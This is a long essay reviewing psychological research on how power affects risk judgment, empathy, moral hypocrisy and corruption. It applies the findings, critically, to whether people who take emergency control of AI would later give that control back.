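Illusory control could make keeping control look safer than returning it, because much depends on the holder's own decisions while they stay and on other people's after a hand-over. If the true risks are 6% for keeping control and 4% for returning it, a holder who halves only the first estimates 3% against 4%, and stays. In general, if the holder's estimates are *a* times the true risk of keeping control and *b* times the true risk of returning it, keeping it looks safer whenever *a*/*b* is smaller than the true risk of returning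 control divided by the true risk of keeping it. Here that ratio is 4/6, so a holder who judges the risk of returning control correctly (*b* = 1) will make the wrong choice if they underestimate the risk of keeping it by more than a third.

The die experiment resembles this choice because participants decided whether to roll the die themselves or let someone else roll it, with the same odds either way. However, it is weak evidence because it relied on the recall task, and a die is much simpler than a decision about AI. The uneven judgment of risk is therefore a plausible prediction about people in power, not an established fact.

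Boldness might even make it easier to hand over power. Returning control means trusting other people, and the negotiators who felt more powerful were more willing to risk doing so. A leader who feels secure and optimistic may accept a hand-over that a frightened one would refuse. General evidence on risk-taking therefore does not show whether power makes people more or less likely to give it up.

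A sense of responsibility may make a holder of power less reckless with the AI systems, but whether it makes them more willing to hand over control depends on which choice they consider riskier. Someone who took control to prevent a catastrophe will probably consider returning it riskier, and may therefore keep it out of caution.

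## Power and attention to other people

Someone deciding whether to give up power has to consider more than risk, because other people may want the power back and may suffer while they wait. Psychologists have long suspected that power makes people less responsive to others, and they usually describe this as a loss of empathy. But "empathy" can mean reading emotions (working out what another person feels), sharing distress (feeling bad because someone else does), or caring (wanting things to go better for that person), which psychologists often call compassion or empathic concern. A skilled interrogator can read a prisoner's fear without sharing it or wanting to relieve it, and a surgeon may care a great deal about a patient without sharing the patient's distress.

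### Listening to a stranger's troubles

Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues (2008), in *Power, Distress, and Compassion*, measured power, distress and compassion in the same conversations. They paired 118 students with strangers of the same sex and gave them a questionnaire on their sense of power, with items such as "I can get others to do what I want". The partners then took turns describing an event from the past five years that had caused them great suffering. Many talked about a death or serious illness, a break-up or their parents' divorce. After each turn, both people rated their own feelings, and the listener also rated how distressed the speaker had seemed. The results concern people who generally feel influential, because the researchers neither primed feelings of power nor gave anyone power.

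Listeners with a weaker sense of power felt more distress and compassion when the speaker was more distressed (standardised slopes of 0.36 and 0.31, where 0 means no relationship). Listeners with a stronger sense of power showed no reliable increase in either. Independent raters judged that this second group had heard slightly more intense stories, so milder stories can't explain the difference.

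Yet the two groups were about equally accurate in judging how distressed the speaker was, and neither was very accurate. The correlation between the listener's guess and the speaker's own rating was 0.22 for listeners with a strong sense of power and 0.24 for the rest. With roughly 59 people in each half, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.25, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in accuracy.

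As the speaker's distress increased, the more powerful listeners showed a larger rise in a heart-rhythm measure that tends to go up when people calm themselves. Van Kleef and colleagues tentatively suggest that these listeners were dampening their reaction. If so, they must have noticed the distress at some level.

The study can't show that feeling powerful caused any of this. Van Kleef and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that people who feel influential may already have good social networks and little interest in a new friend.

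### Do powerful people misread others?

The E-on-the-forehead experiment made famous the claim that power makes people worse at taking others' perspectives, but the priming evidence behind it has mostly failed to replicate. In *On power and its corrupting effects*, Tobore (2023) still treats it as settled, citing work in which people with more power were worse at recognising emotion from tone of voice. In discussing empathy and power, he omits the experiments with contrary results.

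*Give a Person Power and He or She Will Show Interpersonal Sensitivity* (Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall, 2009) reports four studies, each with a different test of how accurately people judge others. In one, 76 people interacted from positions of high or low power. Two others used priming, one with power-related words (134 people) and one with the recall task (96 people), and both included a neutral condition. Participants with high power consistently judged other people more accurately than those with low power. In the fourth study, 157 people adopted an empathic, an egoistic or a neutral style of leadership, and powerful people were more accurate with the empathic style than with the egoistic one.

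The two priming studies are as suspect as any other small priming study, whatever their results. The study that used positions is more useful, although it was also small.

Schmid Mast and colleagues also found that feeling respected and proud accounted for part of the advantage. Respect is part of status rather than power, so a person can lose it and still hold power. Someone who took control of AI with broad public support might read people well at first but less well several years later, if much of the public has come to resent them.

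Hall, Schmid Mast and Latu's (2015) meta-analysis, *The vertical dimension of social relations and accurate interpersonal perception*, grouped power with status, social class and dominance as a personality trait. The results depended on what researchers had measured. People of higher social class did better on standard tests of interpreting others' cues, and people whom experimenters had placed in a higher position remembered others' words more accurately. Dominant people were neither better nor worse overall at interpreting cues, though the type of dominance mattered. Ma, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *The Role of Social Power in Neural Responses to Others’ Pain*, give the meta-analysis's average correlation as 0.07, equivalent to a d of about 0.14.

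An average that small could result from larger effects in opposite directions that partly cancel out, and it is hard to interpret because it mixes power with social class. Still, it does not support the idea that powerful people generally fail to notice what others feel.

### Responses in the brain

Some researchers have looked for signs of empathy that don't depend on what participants report. In *Power Changes How the Brain Responds to Others*, Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi (2014) studied motor resonance, in which similar brain networks become active when a person performs an action and when they watch someone else perform it. Obhi told the Rubin Museum that earlier research on mimicry had prompted the experiment. People who feel powerless often copy a powerful person's gestures, and the powerful copy much less in return.

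Participants in high-power, low-power and neutral groups did the recall task and then watched a video of a hand squeezing a rubber ball. During the video, the researchers used transcranial magnetic stimulation, which applies a brief magnetic pulse to the scalp, to measure the excitability of the part of the brain that controls movement. Resonance was lower in the high-power group than in the low-power group.

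Tobore describes this result as evidence that resonance falls as people accumulate power, but no participant accumulated power during the experiment. The finding also needs a larger replication before anyone relies on it heavily. A hand squeezing a ball expresses no emotion, so someone could mirror the movement less and still notice that the person was upset.

Ma, Wu and Zhang tested whether power changes how people respond to others' pain. They assigned students alternately to high or low power, had them do the recall task, and then recorded their brain activity through electrodes on the scalp while they looked at photographs of hands and feet in painful or harmless situations. They analysed data from 38 people, 19 in each group. Painful pictures produced stronger responses than harmless ones at two stages of processing, an early one linked to emotion and a later one linked to evaluation.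 The size of this difference did not vary significantly between the two groups. The high-power group rated the painful pictures as slightly more painful than the low-power group did (5.94 against 5.60 on a nine-point scale), but chance could easily explain that.

Ma and colleagues instead emphasise a stronger response in the high-power group to all the pictures within the first 160 milliseconds, which they interpret as sharper sensory processing. The result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). They had planned to measure the average response at this stage but switched to the peak response after seeing the data. They acknowledge that the sample was probably too small and that they had no control group. The experiment therefore provides little evidence for or against an effect of power on empathy.

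Research at Cambridge further supports the view that power dulls people's reactions to others' pain. In two studies from a doctoral thesis, *The Effect of Power on Empathy for Pain*, participants with a stronger sense of power responded with less empathy to photographs of needles going into a hand. Unlike the conversation study, two further studies in the thesis randomly assigned people to be managers or subordinates. Luo and Schnall (2023), in *Exploring the Effect of Social Power on Empathy for Pain*, a conference poster from the same university, report that powerful participants were less empathetic across five studies and that the effect varied with personality. The poster's summary gives no sample or effect sizes.

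### Concern for others

Guo and Yun report much larger effects in *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence* (2026). In their first experiment, 146 Chinese students did the recall task and then rated statements such as "Right now, I feel sensitive to others' emotions". They also took an implicit association test, which compares how quickly people sort words when violent words share a response key with unpleasant words versus pleasant ones. A higher score means a stronger automatic link between violence and unpleasantness.

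The high-power group rated its empathy at 4.14 out of 7, compared with 5.33 for the low-power group (d = 1.45). Violence scores averaged 0.99 in the high-power group and 1.25 in the low-power group (d = 1.21), so both groups had strongly negative associations with violence, but the high-power group's were weaker. In a statistical model, lower empathy accounted for about two-fifths of that difference.

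These numbers are hard to believe as effects of power. The essays changed participants' sense of power by only d = 0.55, so the supposed effect was more than twice as large as the change meant to have caused it. Someone who has just described depending on another person may report being sensitive to emotions because the episode was about that, or because the purpose of the questions seems obvious. There was also no neutral group.

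In the second experiment, 178 students searched a grid of characters for hidden words, most of them related to power or to powerlessness. The difference in violence scores was smaller this time (d = 0.41). The priming had the largest effect on students who had earlier reported little concern for others, a smaller effect on those in the middle, and none on those who had reported a lot of concern. Guo and Yun conclude that an empathic disposition may protect people against the effects of power.

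In *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power*, Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001) compared people with a communal orientation, who tend to respond to what others need, with people who have an exchange orientation and expect a comparable return for what they give. They predicted that power would remind communal people of their responsibilities and exchange-oriented people of their own interests. Across three studies, the effect of power depended on orientation, with communal participants responding in a more socially responsible way. One study primed power with words, and the other two with ordinary features of the participants' surroundings.

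If that is right, studies with different mixes of people would get different results, which could explain part of the dispute over whether power lowers or raises sensitivity. The broader version in *Power as Active Self* also covers the emotions and goals active at the time, and is close to Sabey's comparison of power to caffeine. But both experiments with personality measures used priming, and neither followed anyone over years in office, so they don't show whether communal people stay communal after they take power.

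### Unable to notice, or less need to respond

Powerful people might respond less to others for two main reasons. Power might leave them unable to give others proper attention, for instance because they have too many people and decisions to deal with. Or they might notice but have less reason to react, since they depend less on what others think of them. For example, a manager can usually ignore an employee's bad mood, while the employee has to do something about the manager's.

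If powerful people are less able to read others' feelings, they should make more mistakes even when they would benefit from being right. If they just have less need to pay attention, they should stay accurate, or become accurate again as soon as they want something from the other person, while their concern stays low.

The evidence on accuracy better fits the explanation that powerful people have less need of others. Schmid Mast and colleagues found that powerful people judged others more accurately, the average effect across the wider literature is close to zero, and Van Kleef's more powerful listeners judged distress about as accurately as the other listeners. The more powerful listeners also wanted less to get to know their partners, and the speakers felt less connected to them. When the researchers adjusted for that desire, the link between the speaker's distress and the less powerful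 listeners' reactions disappeared. However, they measured the desire after the conversation, so some listeners may have wanted to get to know the speaker because the story had moved them, rather than being moved because they already wanted to know the speaker.

Inzlicht, who worked on the motor resonance experiment, also favours motivation as the explanation. The Varsity's *Being richer makes us worse people study says* (2014) reports his view that everyone is capable of empathy, but whether they use that capacity depends on whether they want to. A better test would assign real power at random and pay some participants for judging others correctly. If payment closed the gap in accuracy between powerful and powerless people, inability could not explain it.

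### When the public asks for the power back

No one in these experiments asked a powerful person to step down. The students who talked about a death or a divorce weren't angry with the listener, and the listener could not have solved the problem by giving something up. But the two explanations lead to different predictions about a powerful person who is told to step down.

Suppose a government took emergency control of AI, and three years later large crowds march to demand that it give that control back. Leaders who cannot attend to other people will misjudge the crowds, perhaps taking them for a noisy minority or expecting their anger to pass. Better information might then help, for example from independent polls or from advisers who are free to bring bad news.

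A power holder with little need to respond to protesters will understand their demand and stay in power anyway. Van Kleef and colleagues cite negotiation experiments in which people with little power conceded more to an angry opponent than to a happy one, while people with more power didn't adjust their demands to the opponent's emotion. They also cite evidence that powerful parties do react to an opponent's emotions when this serves their own goals. A power holder could use an accurate understanding of the protesters to divide them or wait them out, and more polls would only make that easier. The power holder would have a reason to respond only if they needed something from the public, such as votes, taxes or labour. Emergency control of AI could remove much of that need if AI systems did the work.

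To distinguish a power holder who is unable to listen from one who has less need to, outsiders could look at how the holder treats people whom the holder still depends on. If the engineers who maintain the holder's systems complain and get a quick answer while protesters get none, the holder is able to listen but has less need to listen to the public.

Strong concern for others would not necessarily lead someone to give up power either. A compassionate person in power who still fears a catastrophe may share the marchers' distress but keep power for their sake.

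## How people in power justify themselves

People who keep power against others' wishes usually have reasons, which they often believe. Some of these reasons may come from the experience of being in charge. David Kipnis, whose studies in the 1970s popularized role assignment, proposed an early account of how managing people can lower a manager's opinion of them.

### From giving orders to thinking less of people

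For *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), Kipnis put 28 business students in charge of supposed workers in a simulated company. Half had formal powers, such as raising or cutting a worker's pay or transferring the worker, while the others could only persuade. According to MacLellan's *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (2013), the students with formal powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in only 32 (16%).

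Students without formal powers were also almost three times as likely to attribute the workers' effort to the workers' own motivation, while students with powers more often attributed it to something external, such as pay. The students with powers rated their workers lower, and those who had tried most often to influence the workers rated the workers' worth lowest. When Kipnis asked whether they would like to meet a worker for a coffee or a Coke, 35% of the students with powers said yes, compared with 79% of the others.

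Kipnis's findings suggest that using power over people can lead managers to distance themselves from them. A manager who offers a worker a bonus and then sees more work can credit the bonus, and so their own decision to offer it. The worker then seems to the manager to have little drive, to deserve less praise and to be less interesting company. This could happen even to a manager who wasn't unkind or arrogant at the start.

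The experiment supports the separate parts of this sequence better than their order. For example, a student who already thought the workers were lazy might have pressed them harder. The groups were also small. If each had 14 students, the answers about coffee came from 5 people in one group and 11 in the other, and chance would produce a gap that large in about 5% of such experiments. Kipnis found no difference in self-esteem, so the students with powers thought less of their workers but didn't think more of themselves in general.

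MacLellan searched for a published replication and asked several experts, but found none. His own attempt was a pilot in which seven students supervised two imaginary workers by e-mail. He reports that they used their powers in only 2 of 28 messages and suggests that management has become less coercive since 1972. But he counted only punishments, and every student who could offer a pay rise did so. He found no clear differences in how the students rated their workers, but seven students were almost certainly too few to reveal any, and three of them said they doubted that the workers existed.

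### Strict with others, lenient with oneself

Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky (2010) argue in *Power Increases Hypocrisy* that power makes people hold others to moral standards that they do not keep themselves. They ran five experiments with 338 Dutch students.

In Experiment 1, 61 students did the recall task. Half of them then rated how acceptable it is to over-report travel expenses. The other half rolled two ten-sided dice in a private cubicle and reported the result, which determined how many tickets they got in a lottery with prizes of up to €100. Honest reports should average about 50. In the dice group, students who had recalled having power claimed more tickets than those who had recalled lacking it (p = 0.04). In the expenses group, however, those who had recalled having power tended to judge over-reporting more harshly (p = 0.08).

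Expenses and lottery tickets are hard to compare, so in each of the other experiments everyone judged the same act. Some students rated how acceptable it would be to do it themselves, and others how acceptable it would be for other people to do it, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (fully acceptable).

| Experiment and source of power | Act | High power: own / others' | Low power: own / others' |
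|---|---|---|---|
| 2: role of prime minister or civil servant | Speeding when late | 7.63 / 6.33 | 7.23 / 7.33 |
| 3: recall task | Leaving earnings off a tax return | 7.57 / 6.63 | 6.84 / 7.70 |
| 4: word puzzle | Keeping an abandoned bicycle | 4.43 / 2.93 | 3.16 / 4.70 |
| 5: recall of deserved power or powerlessness | Keeping an abandoned bicycle | 6.90 / 5.09 | 4.38 / 4.69 |
| 5: recall of undeserved power or powerlessness | Keeping an abandoned bicycle | 3.87 / 6.00 | 4.29 / 5.07 |

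In Experiments 2 to 4 by Lammers and colleagues, students with high power excused themselves more readily than they excused others. Students with low power either showed no difference or were harder on themselves, which the researchers call "hypercrisy".

Experiment 5 tested whether this hypocrisy depends on legitimacy. Students recalled having or lacking power in a position they felt they did or did not deserve. Those who recalled deserved power were again more lenient with themselves than with others, though the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Those who recalled undeserved power were much stricter with themselves than with others (p = 0.01). Lammers and colleagues conclude that power leads to hypocrisy only when people feel entitled to their power, because they then also feel entitled to bend the rules.

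The last experiment repeats only half of the earlier pattern, since the students with deserved power judged others slightly less strictly than the powerless did (5.09 against 4.69). The strictness of the students with undeserved power also has a simpler explanation, which is that writing about a position they did not deserve may have made them feel guilty. Guilt could make them hard on themselves whether or not power had any effect.

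The hypocrisy in these experiments is a difference between group averages, and no individual student contradicted themselves. Each student either judged or acted, or rated either their own conduct or other people's.

### How far to trust the hypocrisy results

Diederik Stapel was second author on *Power Increases Hypocrisy*. In 2011 he was exposed for inventing data in many of his publications, and university inquiries later found fraud in dozens of them. The paper's published abstract carries no retraction notice, and its corresponding author was Lammers, not Stapel, but neither fact establishes that the data are sound.

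The results would need confirmation even without Stapel's involvement. Three of the five experiments used the recall task, and a fourth used a word puzzle. Only Experiment 2 assigned roles. It had 42 participants, and the difference between prime ministers and civil servants fell just short of significance (p = 0.068). The accepted manuscript also gives conflicting sample sizes for Experiments 3 and 4. The statistics in its text imply 72 and 74 participants, while those in its table imply 88 and 42, and only the table's figures fit the stated total.

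The 2017 speeding experiment found no significant overall effect of recalling power, so it does not strengthen the evidence for the double standard, which remains plausible but weakly supported.

### Rules, outcomes and promises

Lammers and Stapel also reported in 2009 that people with power tend to judge right and wrong by rules, while people without it tend to judge by results. In 2024 other researchers repeated one of those experiments with 99 participants. After the recall task, participants read about a doctor whose patient does not know he has a fatal disease. Hospital rules require the doctor to tell him at once, but the patient's girlfriend begs the doctor to wait until after the couple's booked holiday.

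On a nine-point scale where 9 meant telling him immediately, the high-power group averaged 6.96 and the low-power group 5.70. The effect was in the same direction as the original but smaller, with a d of about 0.45, while the original result converts to about 1.2. The researchers also surveyed 196 employees in China about a father who takes confidential work home, against company rules, because nobody else can look after his child. Employees with subordinates were slightly less willing to approve, perhaps because enforcing such rules is part of their job.

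In two further experiments, participants considered sacrificing one person to save five, or one sculpture to save five. Power made people more reluctant to sacrifice the sculpture. When lives were at stake, people with and without power gave similar answers.

These findings give limited support to the idea that power makes people more likely to keep a promise to return control. They support it because such a promise is a rule, and people usually justify breaking it by appealing to outcomes. But the participants mostly judged what somebody else should do, and the effect disappeared when lives were at stake. Anyone with emergency control of AI would believe that lives were at stake.

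### Entitlement and overrated understanding

Entitlement is the feeling that one deserves more than other people. *Power shapes power construal* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2024) reports three studies, with 895 participants in total, on how entitlement relates to people's ideas of what power is for. In the first study, 261 Americans did the recall task and then rated how much they agreed that powerful people use their power to benefit others, and that they use it for their own ends. Participants who had recalled having power agreed more with the generous description (5.08 out of 7) than with the selfish one (4.19). Those who had recalled lacking power rated the two about equally.

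Wang and colleagues call the generous description a "prosocial gloss" because earlier research found powerful people to be selfish. Their own studies did not measure behaviour. People who had just described a time they had power may have chosen an episode they were proud of and generalised from it.

The evidence on entitlement is weaker still. Participants rated how entitled powerful people are, not how entitled they themselves felt. In one study, people who had recalled lacking power saw the powerful as slightly more entitled (d = 0.24). The text reports the same result for the other study, but the printed averages show the opposite. At most, these studies suggest that people who feel powerful readily talk about serving others, so such talk tells outsiders little about a leader's intentions.

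People in power may also overrate how well they understand the systems they control. Psychologists call this kind of overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Most people, for example, think they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) tested whether people in power have this illusion about the systems they control, using three preregistered studies with 607 participants.

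In the first study, some participants imagined choosing a flatmate (high power) and others imagined urgently needing a room (low power). Everyone rated their understanding of several devices or everyday procedures, explained three of them in writing, and then rated their understanding again. For devices, the high-power group's average rating fell from 2.61 to 2.10 out of 7, and the low-power group's fell from 2.53 to 2.33. The other two studies found no such difference. The average correlation between power and the illusion of understanding was only 0.07, with an interval that included zero.

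Körner and colleagues found clearer signs of general overconfidence, but only in an unplanned analysis of the first study. For procedures such as cooking pasta, the high-power group rated its own knowledge at 4.43, while judges who read its explanations rated it at 3.88. The low-power group rated its knowledge at 4.24, and the judges rated it at 4.20. Most of the difference between the groups came from the high-power group's poorer explanations rather than its higher self-ratings.

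### Hubris syndrome

David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who had trained as a doctor, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson argued in *Hubris Syndrome* (2009) that using power successfully for a long time can change a leader's personality. They described the change as a disorder that develops in office and usually fades after the leader leaves.

Owen and Davidson listed 14 signs. A diagnosis requires at least three, including at least one of the five that they considered unique to the syndrome:

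- identifying oneself with the nation or organisation
- speaking of oneself in the third person or as "we"
- being certain that history or God will vindicate one's decisions
- restless, reckless and impulsive behaviour
- being so sure that a course is morally right that one ignores its cost or likely results

Most of the other signs overlap with narcissistic personality disorder. Owen and Davidson applied the list to a century of American presidents and British prime ministers and concluded that George W. Bush, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair, among others, had developed the syndrome.

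Diagnosing leaders with hubris syndrome from biographies is unreliable because the biographers know how the leaders' decisions turned out. They may call a leader who started a disastrous war reckless and one who won a similar war bold, even if both decided in the same way. Ordinary features of the job can also be mistaken for symptoms, since a prime minister who says "we" may mean the cabinet. And a leader who seems arrogant after eight years may have been arrogant before taking office, when fewer people were writing about them. Raters could avoid some of these problems by scoring speeches and letters from before, during and after a leader's time in office without knowing when each was written. For now, the syndrome is a useful list of warning signs but not an established disorder.

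### How staying can come to seem a duty

Suppose an agency takes emergency control of AI, and its director sincerely promises to return it to parliament after three years. She closes dangerous projects, moves engineers to safer ones and personally approves each use of the most capable model. When no catastrophe follows, she concludes that her control prevented one. Kipnis's students also credited results to something they controlled, and research on illusory control suggests a similar tendency. But the absence of a disaster is much harder to interpret than a worker's output, because a quiet year looks the same whether she prevented a catastrophe or none was coming.

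She then starts to doubt that anyone else could do the job. She thinks her staff do well because she directs them, and that members of parliament are ignorant or self-interested. Kipnis's lower ratings support this step, and *Power corrupts, but control doesn't* cites studies in which powerful people were more cynical and undervalued others. But giving an imaginary worker a lower rating is very different from rejecting a successor. She may also spend less time with people who could change her mind. The evidence for this is mostly Kipnis's question about coffee, and a busy schedule could have the same effect.

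When the three years are up, she would still condemn a foreign government for keeping its emergency powers past the deadline, but she considers her own case different. The hypocrisy experiments found this double standard, and their weaknesses apply here too. She may also revise the principle until it fits what she is doing, so that a promise to leave after three years becomes a promise to leave when it is safe. Rustichini and Villeval (2012), in an abstract quoted in the forum post *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, report a laboratory experiment in which people adjusted their moral principles to their actions as much as they adjusted their actions to their principles. That finding concerns people in general, so people may revise their principles this way even without power.

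Finally, people in power may come to see leaving as desertion. Psychologists distinguish between seeing power as an opportunity to do what one wants and as a responsibility for things that only the holder can manage. A conscientious director will probably see it as a responsibility, and if she believes that only she can manage, she will think it wrong to leave. The argument from extinction risk makes that conclusion seem even stronger. This last step is an inference without direct evidence, and none of these experiments followed the same people through the whole sequence.

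The director could go through all of these steps and still be right that parliament is not ready. Asking her to explain in detail how a hand-over would fail might help show whether she knows this or only assumes it. In research by Körner and colleagues, people rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain something such as a zip, and power made little difference to this. But a hand-over is far more complicated, and she might also persuade herself as she talked.

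### The legitimate rescuer

Someone who takes control to prevent a catastrophe is likely to feel entitled to that control, especially if the danger was real and the public was grateful. If the legitimacy result holds outside the laboratory, that person would excuse their own broken promises more easily than someone who privately doubted their right to rule.

But the experiment did not separate the different reasons people can feel entitled to power. A director who believes parliament lent her power has a reason to give it back, because her right to it depends on parliament's terms. If she instead believes she earned it by saving everyone, she lacks that reason, and her claim may seem stronger to her with every year that passes without disaster. Seeing oneself as a rescuer is therefore most worrying when it replaces someone else's mandate as the justification for holding power.

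Lammers and colleagues suggest that exposing power as illegitimate, or damaging a leader's reputation through gossip and derision, could restrain self-serving behaviour. But contempt could also make a leader behave worse. Fast et al. (2012) studied people who have power but little status, a combination that can be "toxic" according to a Medical Xpress summary (2011). They reason that low status feels threatening and that power frees people to act on their feelings, so a leader whom nobody respects may mistreat subordinates.

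A leader can doubt her right to power without losing other people's respect, or lose their respect without doubting that right. For example, a leader who is convinced she is rescuing people may feel insulted when protesters call her a tyrant, but remain just as certain that she should stay.

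## Behaviour when the power is real

Most of the experiments on self-justification asked people to remember or imagine having power, and few participants could gain anything by misusing it. Researchers who give people real control over others' money can see how those people use it and whether they live up to standards they have just endorsed.

### Dividing other people's money

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues ran two experiments with students at a Swiss business school (*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, 2015). In the first, they randomly assigned 162 of the 478 participants to be leaders and the rest to be followers. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how much to pay themselves and their followers, who sat in the same room and had no say.

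By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190, with 100 points worth $5.60. A leader could give up 10 points so that everyone received 210, or take an extra 50 points, which reduced the followers' combined total by 60 and left the group poorer. The instructions listed the payments without describing any choice as selfish.

Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Some also had a fourth option, to take an extra 150 points at a total cost of 180. The table shows how the harmful options changed the default payments, and the estimated share of leaders who chose one. Bendahan and colleagues call these choices corrupt.

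| Leader's power | Taking 50 points | Taking 150 points | Leaders who took either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | follower loses 60 | not available | 39% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | each follower loses 20 | not available | 61% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | follower loses 60 | follower loses 180 | 59% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | each follower loses 20 | each follower loses 60 | 78% |

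Even among leaders with the least power, about two in five enriched themselves at their followers' expense, compared with nearly four in five of those with the most power.

Bendahan and colleagues explain the increase with a simple model. Let x be the amount a leader takes, n the most that the group considers acceptable, and p the leader's power. The leader's satisfaction is then

U(x) = L + lx − k(p) · max(x − n, 0)

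Here L is what the leader starts with, l is the gain from each unit taken, and k(p) is the discomfort of taking each unit beyond n. The leader stops at n if k(p) is greater than l, and takes as much as possible if it is smaller. The model assumes that k(p) falls as power p rises, so a leader who would have stopped at n can start taking as much as possible after gaining more power.

The experiment did not measure this discomfort, though, and leaders could have behaved this way even if it stayed the same. If breaking the norm feels as bad as losing 100 points, however much the leader takes, that leader will turn down an extra 50 points but accept an extra 150. Having more followers also reduced the harm to each one from 60 points to 20, so a leader who dislikes hurting anyone badly would take the 50 points more readily from three people than from one. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this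 second problem and compare it to a politician who steals from taxpayers, each of whom loses very little.

Power may therefore have made these leaders more corrupt by giving them better opportunities rather than by weakening their consciences. Someone with emergency control of AI would have similar opportunities. They could gain a great deal by delaying the hand-over another year, while the harm to each member of the public might seem small.

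### Standards the leaders had endorsed

The second experiment tested whether leaders would follow a standard they had helped set. Before anyone knew who would lead, Bendahan and colleagues asked 270 students which payment a responsible leader should choose. About 81% chose the default, 16% the equal split and 3% the harmful option. The researchers told everyone the results.

The analysis covered 168 leaders, each of whom made 15 decisions in three stages of five. Each leader began with one follower and a default option that paid the leader 100 points and the follower 70. The harmful option paid the leader 150 and the follower 10. Every 100 points were now worth $2. For 96 leaders, nothing changed after that. The other 72 gained two more followers in the second stage. In the third stage, they also gained an option that paid the leader 250 points and left each follower with 10.

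Nearly all the leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader would choose the default or the equal split. Of the leaders who said this, 47% of those who stayed at low power never took a harmful option in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those who gained power. This gap probably exaggerates the effect of power, because the leaders who later gained power were already making slightly more harmful choices in the first stage, when everyone had the same options (a correlation of 0.17). The effect was still clear in an analysis of how each leader changed over time, which largely avoids this problem.

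For leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of choosing a harmful option in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% after they gained followers, and to 39% after they gained the extra, more lucrative option. For the other leaders, it stayed between 13% and 15%. The first increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), so the clearest change came with the extra option.

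Bendahan and colleagues suggest that power may corrupt gradually, but their experiment cannot show this, because the high-power leaders received more power at each stage and never spent long at the same level. The low-power leaders had complete control over one person's pay for 15 rounds and did not become more selfish. That is mildly reassuring, but the game lasted only one session.

The paper also describes the leaders who held out as having kept their word, although none had promised anything. They had only said what a responsible leader should do, and people often fall short of standards they have not promised to meet. Iversen (2024), in *Politicians Institutional Incentives And Citizen Welfare*, studied promises in a dictator game with politicians and non-politicians in India. The politicians appeared more averse to breaking a promise, while being visible to others mattered more to the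 non-politicians.

Politicians may have learned that broken promises lose votes, or people who take promises seriously may be more likely to enter politics. This comparison cannot separate the two explanations. The difference matters for a hand-over because a leader who keeps promises to win votes may stop doing so once they no longer have to face an election.

### Testosterone, honesty and moral identity

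Power affected some of the Swiss leaders more than others. Bendahan and colleagues had measured testosterone in the students' saliva three weeks before the game. The estimated effect of power on the growth in harmful choices was more than twice as large for leaders with high testosterone (one standard deviation above average) as for leaders with low testosterone (one below), but it was clear in both groups.

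This finding needs replication. The men had on average more than five times as much testosterone as the women, and men's harmful choices also increased more over time. The analysis adjusted for sex, but 168 leaders is a small sample for separating the effects of sex and testosterone. Mead (2018) suggests that narcissism, especially its entitled and exploitative side, may connect power to corruption. If so, gaining power should increase narcissism most in people with high testosterone.

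Bendahan and colleagues expected honesty, measured with a personality questionnaire, to protect leaders from the effects of power. Honest leaders made fewer harmful choices at the start, but the researchers found no sign that power changed them less than it changed the others. Choosing an honest leader is still worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee how they will behave once they have more power.

DeCelles and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012). They studied moral identity, or how central being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. People with a weak moral identity behaved more selfishly when they felt powerful, while people with a strong one behaved less selfishly. This resembles the earlier finding that power makes communal people more responsible.

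The two results do not directly contradict each other, because honesty and moral identity are different traits. The kind of power also differed. DeCelles and colleagues studied the feeling of power, whereas the Swiss leaders controlled other people's pay. Even if moral identity protects people from selfishness, it may be no better than compassion at making a leader who fears a catastrophe willing to leave.

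### Followers who can resist

The Swiss followers had to accept whatever their leaders decided. Gordon and Puurtinen (2025) gave followers a way to fight back in *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*. They put 256 students at a Finnish university into groups of four and randomly made one member of each group the proposer. In each round after the first, the proposer divided 100 points, keeping up to 70 and splitting the rest equally among the other three.

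From the third round, each follower could contribute up to 10 points to a common pot. The more the pot contained, the more likely the proposer was to lose that round's points. Followers kept their shares whether or not the proposer lost points, but never got their contributions back, so each was better off in that round leaving the others to contribute. The researchers varied how much the followers had to contribute for a good chance of success, and in one condition they could not resist at all.

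On average, proposers gave themselves about 34 points when resistance was easy, 37 when it was moderately difficult, 48 when it was hard and 49 when it was impossible. An equal division would have given everyone 25. Proposers became more generous as soon as they learned that followers could resist, before anyone had done so.

Even the proposers who faced no resistance kept, on average, far less than the 70 points they could have taken. But their unchecked power may have influenced what they thought was fair. After the game, Gordon and Puurtinen asked players how much it was fair for a proposer to keep. Proposers who could not be resisted said 45 points on average, and those who had faced easy resistance said 30. Followers' answers differed little between the same two conditions, averaging 32 and 30.

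These averages are imprecise because they come from only 16 and 20 proposers, but they fit the idea that people adjust their principles to what they have been able to do. Followers for whom resistance was hard also adjusted, becoming more willing to accept unequal offers as the game went on. If emergency control of AI made resistance hard or impossible, both whoever held that control and the public might gradually come to see an unequal arrangement as normal.

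### Politicians in and out of office

Students who lead for an hour may behave differently from people who have won an election. Enemark, Gibson and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians*, therefore recruited Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or lost office. The politicians played games that measured reciprocity, the tendency to repay what others give.

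Bendahan and colleagues used a similar game to measure selfishness. The first player can give 10 points to the second, and the experimenters triple the gift. The second player, who already had 10 points and now has 40, can keep everything or send half back. A reciprocal player sends half back, even though keeping everything would leave them with more points.

Holding office made the Zambian politicians more reciprocal. This could be good or bad for the public, because honest and corrupt political deals both often depend on people repaying favours. Legislators who trade votes must trust each other to deliver, and a contractor who bribes an official in advance cannot go to court if the official does nothing.

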